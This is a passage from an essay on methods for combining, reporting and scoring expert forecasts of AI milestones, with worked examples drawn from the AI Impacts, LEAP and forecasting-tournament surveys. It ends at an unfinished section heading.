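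Thousands of volunteers with varied sources answered the tournament questions, whereas a panel of AI researchers forecasting 2035 has more sources in common and no record from which to estimate *a*. Discussion further weakens the case for extremising, because experts who have pooled their knowledge have already used it in their second estimates. The same concern applies to the project in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, which showed forecasters a simple crowd average and later extremised their combined answers. Forecasters who moved towards that average were partly repeating other people's evidence. An organiser who still wants to extremise an AI forecast should publish the original figure, the new figure and the value of *a*.

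### Averaging whole distributions

When experts give full distributions for a date, the organiser can average them in two ways. The linear pool averages the probabilities that the experts give for each date. Quantile averaging instead averages the dates that they give for each probability level. On a chart of the cumulative curves with dates along the bottom, the linear pool averages the curves vertically and quantile averaging does so horizontally, as *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains.

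Suppose one expert spreads her probability evenly over 2027 through 2030, and another spreads his evenly over 2037 through 2040.

| | First expert | Second expert | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% point | 2027.4 | 2037.4 | 2027.8 | 2032.4 |
| 90% point | 2030.6 | 2040.6 | 2040.2 | 2035.6 |
| Mean | 2029 | 2039 | 2034 | 2034 |
| Standard deviation, in years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 1.2 |

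The quantile average gives an 80% probability that the milestone falls between 2032.4 and 2035.6, although both experts ruled out every date in that range. The linear pool keeps both experts' periods and the gap between them. Its median is ambiguous because any date from 2031 to 2037 has half the probability on each side.

The two methods always give the same mean. The linear pool is wider because its variance equals the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means. Here that is 1.33 + 25 = 26.33, which gives a standard deviation of 5.1 years. Quantile averaging leaves out the second term, the disagreement between experts. In LEAP, disagreement makes up about half of the total variation, so a quantile average would look far more certain than the panel as a whole.

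This can be an advantage if the linear pool is too wide. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) cites a proof that linearly pooling two calibrated forecasts produces one that is too spread out. This happens because good forecasters disagree due to errors that partly cancel, but the linear pool counts their disagreement as extra uncertainty.

To see when each method works, suppose two experts give bell curves of equal width whose central dates are each typically off by four years. The spread of the ideal combined forecast would equal the typical error of the midpoint between those dates.

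| | Typical error of the midpoint | Average spread of linear pool | Spread of quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each states a spread of 4 years, independent errors | 2.8 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Each states a spread of 2 years, independent errors | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Each states a spread of 2 years, errors correlated at 0.6 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

When the experts are well calibrated, both methods produce forecasts that are too wide, though quantile averaging comes closer to the right width. When the experts are overconfident, quantile averaging keeps their overconfidence, while the linear pool offsets some of it. If overconfident experts also share errors, both methods produce forecasts that are too narrow, but the linear pool does better.

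The empirical results conflict too. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) found that quantile averaging did better on forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. *Forecast combinations* reports that Busetti found in 2017 that quantile averaging also beats linear and logarithmic pooling when individual forecasts have large biases. One possible reason is that if one expert is usually five years early and another five years late, the average of their dates can be about right.

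Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, argues against quantile averaging using data from 49 expert panels. In 28 of them, a statistical test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis that the quantile average was well calibrated. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, there would have been about two or three rejections. Quantile averaging gave the most precise forecasts of the methods he compared, but they were too often concentrated on the wrong values.

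For AI dates, the linear pool seems the better default. Experts often disagree because they expect different things to happen, such as an early surge or a long delay, and a date halfway between their forecasts may be the least plausible outcome. The linear pool also works when experts think a milestone may never arrive. If the second expert in the example gave a 40% chance of "never", the linear pool would put the total chance of "never" at 20%. Quantile averaging would give no date for levels above 60%, because it would have to average a year with "never".

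The organiser could also take medians. With an odd number of experts, the median probability at each date and the median date at each probability give the same curve, so the organiser doesn't have to choose between combining forecasts vertically and horizontally. But the median ignores how far away the extreme answers are. Adamczewski's reanalysis of the AI Impacts survey shows how much such choices can change the published dates.

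More elaborate formulas can correct the width of the linear pool. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) recommends one that can make the forecast narrower or wider by passing the pooled probabilities through a flexible curve. The organiser has to fit that curve to past forecasts and outcomes, so the method suits economic or weather forecasters better than a new AI panel.

### Cooke's classical model

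All the formulas so far can give some experts more weight than others. Cooke's classical model tests the experts first to set these weights. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, uses seed questions from the experts' own field. The organiser knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. The experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for both the seed questions and the real ones.

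The first score, statistical accuracy, checks how often the true values fall in each part of an expert's ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, 5% should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. The organiser measures the mismatch by adding up, over the four parts,

observed share × ln(observed share / expected share)

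She multiplies the total by twice the number of questions and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose there are ten seed questions. One expert has 1, 5, 4 and 0 true values in the four parts, which gives a mismatch of 0.075 and a score of 0.68. An overconfident colleague has 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six of the ten true values fall outside his 90% ranges, so his mismatch is 0.75 and his score is only 0.002.

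An expert could do well on this score by giving very wide ranges. The second score, information, therefore rewards concentrated answers. For each question, the organiser adds up

expected share × ln(expected share / share of the possible range)

If a quantity can lie anywhere from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores zero because her answers match an even spread over that range. An expert who answers 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16.

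An expert's weight is her accuracy score times her average information score, and the organiser can give zero weight to anyone whose accuracy falls below a cutoff. If the first expert's information score is 1.5 and her overconfident colleague's is 3, their weights are 1.02 and 0.005. He gets about half a percent of the total weight even though his information score is twice hers. The organiser then uses these weights to combine the forecasts in a linear pool.

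### How well performance weights work

Experts are often poorly calibrated when tested. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate. This is a good reason not to assume that a panel's stated ranges are reliable, and another argument against simply averaging the experts' quantiles.

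Colson and Cooke (2017) found in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of the same 33 studies. But that comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours performance weights. Cross-validation is fairer because it sets the weights on some of the seed questions and judges them on the rest. With 80% of the questions used to set the weights, performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that strong would be about 0.001.

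Performance weighting scored better overall because its forecasts were more precise. On the held-out questions, they had about 75% of the statistical accuracy of the equally weighted forecasts but roughly twice the information, and the comparison multiplies the two scores. A reader who mainly wants to avoid ranges that miss the true value could reasonably prefer equal weights. Cross-validation can't show whether skill on the seed questions carries over to the real ones, since it only compares seed questions with each other.

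With few questions, luck has a large effect on the weights. If one more true value had fallen below the first expert's low value instead of just above it, her accuracy score would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.30, and her weight by more than half. Even perfectly calibrated experts get accuracy scores spread across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The method is therefore better at finding badly overconfident experts than at ranking the rest.

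An organiser without seed questions can weight experts by other signs of quality. In *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) tried weights based on measures such as the experts' reasoning and their openness to changing their minds. Most methods performed very similarly, so an organiser needs a good reason to use complicated weights.

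### Seed questions for AI

Useful seed questions for an AI panel are hard to write because they need to test how well an expert can predict the progress of AI systems in future years. One option is to ask about unpublished test results, such as the share of tasks that a current system completed in a private evaluation. The organiser can score these answers immediately, and they would show how well an expert understands today's systems. But they would be a weak test of how well she judges the pace of change, and staff at the company that built the system may already know the answer.

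Questions that resolve in three to twelve months test forecasting more directly. The panel could forecast the best score on a new benchmark, the price of running a given model or the size of the largest training run. Experts should give quantiles rather than probabilities of yes-or-no outcomes, because the classical model scores ranges. The organiser couldn't calculate the weights until the answers arrived, but could publish an equally weighted forecast first and add the weighted version later.

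A third option is to show experts the first few scores from an older benchmark, without its name, and ask them to estimate what the score was two years later. This tests how they extend a trend under uncertainty. It won't work if they recognise the series, and accurate estimates could reflect general statistical sense more than knowledge of AI.

The seed questions should also depend on different events. If ten of them cover ten benchmarks on the same date, one unexpectedly strong model could push all ten results above the experts' ranges. The accuracy score would count ten separate misses, although they are closer to one. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, ten questions provide only about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, far too little to set anyone's weight. Spreading the questions over several release dates, and mixing benchmark scores with costs, adoption and hardware,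 would give a fairer test.

The organiser can't tell who is right about 2040 from seed questions about next year, even good ones. For long-range dates, they can use the seed questions to remove or question experts whose ranges are clearly too narrow, then weight the rest equally.

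## Reporting the median and the spread

After combining the experts' answers, an organiser still has to decide which numbers to publish, and that decision can change the headline date by decades. In the best-documented case, the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the same responses about full automation have produced a 50% date of 2047, 2073 or about 2110.

### One survey, three dates

Adamczewski sets the results of the original method next to his own.

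| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, his method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2047 date matches the one Grace and colleagues published. The 2110 date for occupations is six years earlier than their 2116, although both supposedly come from the same method. According to Adamczewski, the original analysis used notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order, so a small mismatch is unsurprising. The mismatch matters little next to the gap of more than 60 years between the answers to the two questions, but it is a good reason not to trust the last digit of such a date.

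Adamczewski's method differs from that of Grace and colleagues in the curves, the questions and the pooling. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each researcher's three answers. This standard curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of the points exactly but usually not all three. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski uses more flexible curves that pass through every point. They represent each person's answers better but barely change the combined result, perhaps because most of the gamma curves fitted acceptably.

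Merging the two questions matters much more. The survey received 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations, and Adamczewski resamples the occupation answers so that the two questions count equally. He argues that readers will remember only one date, and that publishing two lets them pick the one they prefer. He checked 20 articles that cited the survey, and seven gave a date for full automation. In that small sample, six articles gave only the tasks date, one gave both, and none gave only the occupations date.

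Respondents may have understood the two questions as describing different events. If so, the merged date of 2073 isn't a forecast of either event. An organiser can avoid this problem by publishing the two separate dates alongside the merged one.

The third change is to take the median of the researchers' curves instead of the mean. Suppose five experts put the chance of a milestone by some early year at 0%, 0%, 5%, 20% and 75%. The mean is 20% and the median is 5%. For a much later year, they give 20%, 90%, 95%, 100% and 100%, with a mean of 81% and a median of 95%. The median curve starts lower and finishes higher, so the date looks more certain. The same effect appears in the survey, where the 80% date for tasks moved from 2110 to 2103, even though adding the later occupation answers should have delayed it.

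Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that using the median is an improvement, even though it has a large effect on the numbers. He chose it mainly because it gives the same curve whether he combines probabilities or dates. There is therefore no more reason to treat 2073 as the survey's real answer than 2047.

### Two points and a range of opinion

Whatever the method, Adamczewski advises against reducing the survey to the year when the chance reaches 50%. He recommends reporting two points on the combined curve and the range of opinion at each. In his version, the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. The middle half of experts gave chances from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

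Unlike a single year, this wording shows that the combined forecast is uncertain across half a century and that the experts disagree widely about it. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 well above 50%, while another quarter put it below 1%.

"The median expert thinks" is still a simplification, because no researcher answered a question about 2048 or 2103. Those years are read from fitted curves. Some of the range also arises because people who saw different versions of the questions gave different answers. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

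For readers who want one sentence, he suggests calling automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. His shortest version is that automation will most likely become feasible between those years. This is riskier because many readers will take the interval as nearly certain, when it holds only 60% of the probability.

### Three spreads that look alike

A published range can describe the disagreement between experts, a typical expert's own uncertainty, or the sampling error of the median. These can be almost the same size, so they are easy to confuse. LEAP asked what share of sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI. The median answer was 25%, and Murphy and colleagues report several ranges around it.

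| What the range describes | Range |
|---|---|
| Disagreement: the middle half of the experts' medians | 10% to 50% |
| A typical expert's own range: the median of their 25% quantiles to the median of their 75% quantiles | 10% to 43% |
| Both together: the middle half of the pooled distribution | 8.4% to 53.8% |

A reader could easily mistake 10% to 43% for a slightly different calculation of 10% to 50%. An organiser can prevent this by describing each range in terms of what experts expect: "a quarter of experts expect 10% or less, and a quarter expect 50% or more", then "the typical expert sees even odds that the share will fall between 10% and 43%".

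Neither range measures sampling error, which is how much the median might have changed if the organiser had recruited different experts of the same kind. Murphy and colleagues warn that the bands in their charts, which show the spread of experts' medians, are not confidence intervals. The charts by Grace and colleagues do show a 95% confidence interval around the average curve. It is narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which they attribute to the larger sample, not to growing agreement. The number of answers about tasks rose from 461 to 1,714, which on its own would cut the interval's width by nearly half. Adamczewski points out that a band holding 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

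### How far chance could move the median

A small panel can calculate a confidence interval for its median without assuming any particular shape for the answers. Suppose 20 experts, answering separately, give these median dates for a milestone:

2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2032, 2034, 2035, 2036, 2037, 2038, 2040, 2041, 2043, 2046, 2050, 2054, 2060, 2070, 2085, 2110

The panel's median is 2039, halfway between the 10th and 11th answers. Now treat the 20 as a random sample from a large population of similar experts. Each one is equally likely to fall below or above that population's median, like the toss of a coin. The 6th answer lies above the population median only if five or fewer of the 20 fall below it. The chance of that is

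(1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 + 15,504) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 = 2.07%

The numbers in brackets count the ways in which 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 of the 20 answers can fall below the population median. By symmetry, the chance that the 15th answer lies below the population median is also 2.07%. The interval from the 6th answer to the 15th, here 2034 to 2050, therefore has about a 96% chance of containing the population median. The narrower interval from the 7th answer to the 14th has an 88% chance.

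This interval nearly matches the interquartile range, which runs from 2033 to 2052, only because the panel has 20 experts. With 339 experts, as many as LEAP has, a 95% interval would run from about the 151st answer to the 189th. It would cover only the middle 11% of answers, while the interquartile range would still cover half.

The calculation requires separate answers, so it suits first-round estimates. If the experts have talked and all settled on 2039, the interval shrinks to zero, although the panel has learned little about what experts outside it think. The calculation also requires a roughly random sample. Organisers usually recruit by invitation and recommendation, and even in the AI Impacts survey only 15% of the researchers contacted responded, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula suggests.

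A more serious limitation is that the interval describes expert opinion, not when the milestone will arrive. Suppose the whole field relies on a misleading chart, and correcting it would move every expert's date 20 years later. The corrected median would be 2059, outside the interval of 2034 to 2050. The error shifts the sample and the population equally, so recruiting more experts would only narrow the interval around 2039.

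### When opinion has two peaks

Sometimes few forecasters give answers near the middle of the distribution. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that researchers' curves gave for all occupations being automated by 2080 and by 2100. For both years, one large group was near 0% and another near 100%. The answers about tasks were not split this strongly in any year.

Suppose ten experts put the chance of a milestone near 5% and ten put it near 95%. The mean and the median are both about 50%, the same as for a panel in which everyone answers about 50%. A policy maker would want to treat the two panels very differently. In the divided one, half the experts must be badly wrong, and it would be very useful to know which half. Readers can at least see the disagreement in the confidence interval, which runs from about 5% to 95%.

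The organiser should report each group's size and position instead of a figure between them. She should also check whether the question wording caused the split. Wording may have contributed to the split in Adamczewski's plots, because they combine answers to the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions.

### Rounding and words

The 80% date of 2843 for occupations is falsely precise. The average curve approaches 80% extremely slowly because a sizeable minority of researchers expect full automation very late or never, so "not for centuries, if at all" would be as informative. Adamczewski says that rounding 2048 to 2050 and 2103 to 2100 loses nothing of value, which is hard to dispute when the choice of question matters so much more.

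However, there is good evidence that precise probabilities can contain information that coarser ones lose. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, took 888,328 forecasts from the geopolitical tournament that the Good Judgment Project entered. They replaced the exact probabilities with coarser ones that matched common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

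A rough calculation helps reconcile the two. If a well-calibrated forecaster changes her probability by d, her expected squared error rises by d². Rounding to the nearest 10% moves a forecast by at most five percentage points, which raises the expected squared error by at most 0.0025 and by about 0.0008 on average. In the AI Impacts question about tasks, the median chance within 20 years was 30% under one format and effectively 50% under the other. Even if the right answer is exactly halfway, each median is off by ten points, which adds 0.01, or about 12 times the average increase from rounding.

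Rounding therefore causes a small, avoidable loss on a question about next month's election, and a hardly noticeable one on a question about AI in 2045. An organiser can collect exact answers, use them in all calculations, keep them for scoring, and round only the published headline figure. Very small probabilities need more care, because rounding 0.4% to 0% presents an unlikely event as impossible.

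Probability words are a coarser form of rounding. For some questions, Grace and colleagues defined "unlikely" as 10% to 40% and "even chance" as 40% to 60%. The median researcher thought it unlikely that users of leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. On a related question about 2043, the median answer was an even chance that at least some systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. From the words alone, a reader can't tell whether the two medians were 39% and 41% or 10% and 60%.

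Words make a forecast easier to remember, and experts who dislike giving exact numbers may be willing to choose from five or seven phrases. But readers who haven't seen the scale will interpret "unlikely" in their own way. Putting the number next to the word, as Adamczewski does with "unlikely (20%)", prevents this and adds only a few characters.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Two public bodies chose in 2026 to publish no probabilities. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They range from AI in 2030 being about as capable as it was in late 2025 to AI matching or surpassing people at cognitive work. The experts consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress, and the evidence didn't rule out any of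 the four futures.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British policy makers five scenarios, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", but does not assess how likely each one is. It argues that AI involves deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and calculating probabilities can't resolve the uncertainty. Officials can still test a plan against each scenario. If a retraining scheme would help in all five, the case for it doesn't depend on which one is most likely.

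That is a sensible use of scenarios, and it avoids presenting a panel's guesses as measurements. It works less well when a plan helps in one future and wastes money in the others. A department deciding how much to spend on preparing for Take-Off needs some idea of how likely it is. If the report gives none, readers will supply their own, and many will assume that the scenarios are equally likely.

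The way the scenarios were chosen doesn't support that assumption. For its original 2023 set, the Government Office for Science combined the extremes of five uncertainties into 32 possible futures and eliminated the incoherent ones. Experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. The 2026 set has two futures with slow progress and one with a take-off, but this doesn't make slow progress twice as likely as a take-off. The real future may also mix elements of several scenarios, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%.

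A report that leaves out probabilities still makes judgements of likelihood. One of the British report's key findings is that AI capabilities will continue to increase, which implies that a plateau is unlikely, while Hobbs and colleagues consider a plateau plausible. If both gave probabilities, readers could see whether they disagree or just have different thresholds for calling something plausible.

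An organiser can offer both scenarios and probabilities by turning the scenarios into outcomes that don't overlap. The OECD's futures differ partly in how long the tasks AI can do would take a person, from hours to a month. A panel could give the probabilities that the longest task AI reliably completes in 2030 would take a person less than a day, between a day and a month, or more than a month. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* recommends a similar change to LEAP's three-scenario question, asking directly for the probability of each kind of progress. If the experts' answers then cover nearly the whole scale, the organiser has good reason to publish the scenarios without a combined probability and explain why.

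### One result, reported badly and well

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. It would be careless to summarize the result as "Experts expect AGI by 2050."

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then gave dates on the assumption that this happens. The median dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance.

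The 2050 date is therefore conditional. For a single forecaster with exactly those beliefs, the overall chance by any year before 2100 is the conditional chance multiplied by 0.8:

| Year | Chance if AGI is recognised before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Her overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional curve reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 0.8), which is halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. If the probability is spread evenly between those years, the date is about 2057. A forecaster who gave less than a 50% chance of recognition before 2100 would have no overall 50% date this century, however early her conditional median was.

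This calculation works for one person but not necessarily for the panel's medians. Suppose three experts give recognition before 2100 a chance of 50%, 80% and 95%, and their conditional chances for 2050 are 50%, 20% and 90%, in the same order. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two numbers gives overall chances of 25%, 16% and 86%, whose median is 25%. The organiser should therefore multiply each expert's numbers before combining the results.

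The careless summary also omits what counts as AGI and who decides. And it invites comparison with the 2047 date from the AI Impacts survey, which concerned all tasks, including physical ones, and assumed that science continues without major disruption. A better summary takes a paragraph:

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts whether most members of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a professional in the top 10% at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert put the chance at 80%. If this happens, the typical expert gives a 50% chance that it happens by about 2050, and a 50% chance that it happens between about 2040 and 2065. Someone with exactly these views would put the overall chance at 40% by 2050 and 50% by the late 2050s. The 2040 to 2065 range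 describes a typical expert's own uncertainty, not how much the experts disagree, and it doesn't account for mistakes the whole panel shares.

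## Scoring the panel against what happened

Once the date in a forecast arrives, an organiser can compare the panel's answer with the outcome. She needs a rule that turns this comparison into a number. The choice of rule can change how much better one forecast looks than another.

### Two penalties for the same surprise

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

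The squared error, or Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Experts (8.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.95 | 0.84 |
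| Log penalty | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Squared error if there had been no gold | 0.0005 | 0.0074 |
| Log penalty if there had been no gold | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The superforecasters' penalty is 14% larger than the experts' under the squared-error rule and 54% larger under the log rule. A squared error can't exceed 1, so two forecasts near 0% both come close to the maximum when the event happens. The log penalty has no maximum, which suits an organiser who cares whether a rare event had a 2% or a 9% chance. But the penalty is infinite when a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens, so a single careless zero can ruin an otherwise good record.

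Both rules are proper, so they reward honest answers. If an expert believes the chance is q but reports p, her expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

which is smallest when p = q. The plain difference between probability and outcome lacks this property. An expert who believes 30% would expect a penalty of 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p, or 0.3 + 0.4p, and would do best by answering 0%.

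Brier scores from different sources may not be comparable. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives scores of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for regular forecasters' combined forecasts. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 under the version above, but 0.5 under Brier's original version, which also counts the squared error on the probability that the event doesn't happen. A reader needs to know which version was used and how hard the questions were to judge whether 0.146 is a good score.

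### Scoring a range

The Olympiad question asked for a year, so scoring it as a probability for 2025 relies on a cutoff that somebody chose after the event. Scoring the range that each expert gave in advance avoids this. For a range from L to H that should contain the truth with probability c, a proper score is

(H − L) + [2 / (1 − c)] × (distance by which the outcome misses the range)

In LEAP's survey of late 2025, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the leading AI companies would be worth $13 million or less per employee in 2026, and a 25% chance of $21 million or more. The range from $13 million to $21 million is therefore a 50% range, so the multiplier is 4. If the true figure is $15 million, the range scores 8, its width. If the true figure is $25 million, it is $4 million above the range, and the score is 8 + 4 × 4 = 24. A 50% range of $10 million to $30 million would score 20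 in both cases.

With this multiplier, experts can't expect to improve their score by making the range wider or narrower than they believe it should be. Raising H by one unit adds 1 to the penalty, but also takes 4 off if the outcome is still above H. If the chance of that is 25%, the average reduction is also 1, so the expert gains nothing by moving H.

### The tournament's 38 resolved questions

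By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

Behind that tie, the two groups erred differently on particular subjects. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

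| | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance given to the MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| Chance given to the MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| Chance given to the QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
| Chance given to the Olympiad result | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
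| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

In every row, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts might therefore have ranked first in a tournament with more AI questions and last in one with more climate questions. An organiser can make the ranking depend less on the mix of questions by scoring each subject separately and averaging the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that ForecastBench, an ongoing test of language models' forecasting, does this with its two types of question.

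Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula and no evidence that it beat the trend formula. Many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, which favours such formulas.

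### How much four AI questions can prove

Across the four AI results, superforecasters had given the outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. If each figure is the chance of progress at least as great as what occurred, the right comparison is with 50% rather than 100%, because a well-calibrated forecaster would average 50% over many questions when the outcome sets the threshold.

Both groups underestimated AI progress on these four questions, but that doesn't show that they always do. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about 0.1% of the time, and 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about 4% of the time. That would be strong evidence that the superforecasters were biased and fair evidence that the experts were. If all four results rose and fell together, they would count as a single question, and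 averages this low would occur by chance about 10% and 25% of the time. The true chances are somewhere between these two cases, because the same advance in language models probably lifted several of the results.

Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was also almost unrelated to their views on various risks by 2100, with correlations all close to zero.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP's forecasts are newer, and some already have partial outcomes. In the late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problem set from the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute says the 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, which makes the median forecast for 2026 at least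 19 points too low.

A comment under the institute's post notes that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. With 15 problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The benchmark's problems also change over time, and the forecasting question uses the best score, so easier problems can raise the result but harder ones can't lower it. The forecast was still too low, but only by a few problems on one test.

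Another forecast concerned AI systems' 80% time horizons. A system's 80% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the system succeeds 80% of the time. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked for the longest 80% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

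The panel's answers to a second question are harder to reconcile with recent progress. Asked when a system would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. The horizon must double about every seven months to get from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December, but then only every 39 months to get from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight at the end of 2030. Medians of separate questions may not reflect any one person's view, but an organiser who noticed this difference could ask the experts whether they really expected such a slowdown. Even if horizons doubled only every seven months, 3.1 hours would become eight in under ten months.

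### When the test changes before the answer arrives

The year-end forecast has since become harder to score. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, which is too short to test the newest systems. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations for METR. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the updated suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, on which AI is weaker. The same system could therefore get a different horizon in November than in May. An organiser should name the version of the test in the resolution criteria and, if that version is discontinued, score the forecast on both its last result and the first result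 from the new version.

The score also depends on how the horizons are calculated. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the same correction applied to the Mythos figure, 3.1 hours would become 4.0 to 4.6, already above the median forecasts of experts and superforecasters. Questions about the rate of growth would therefore be safer to score than questions about the level.

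It also makes sense to measure errors as ratios, so that answering 3 hours when the truth is 6 counts the same as answering 6 when it is 12. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) supports this for longer tasks. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI rose steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose.

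Measurement error can make even a clear range hard to score. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. By March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought her software forecasts were much too cautious. But the 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers her entire range. If the year-end figure is as noisy, nobody will be able to say with confidence whether the true horizon fell within that range.

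Performance on benchmarks can also differ from performance at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from similar data that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real jobs. OpenAI's and METR's figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different systems and tasks. An expert's forecast of 3.4 hours may have been too low for METR's benchmark and too high for OpenAI's research, so a low score on the benchmark doesn't settle how accurate the forecast was for research.

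### Counting how often the ranges hold

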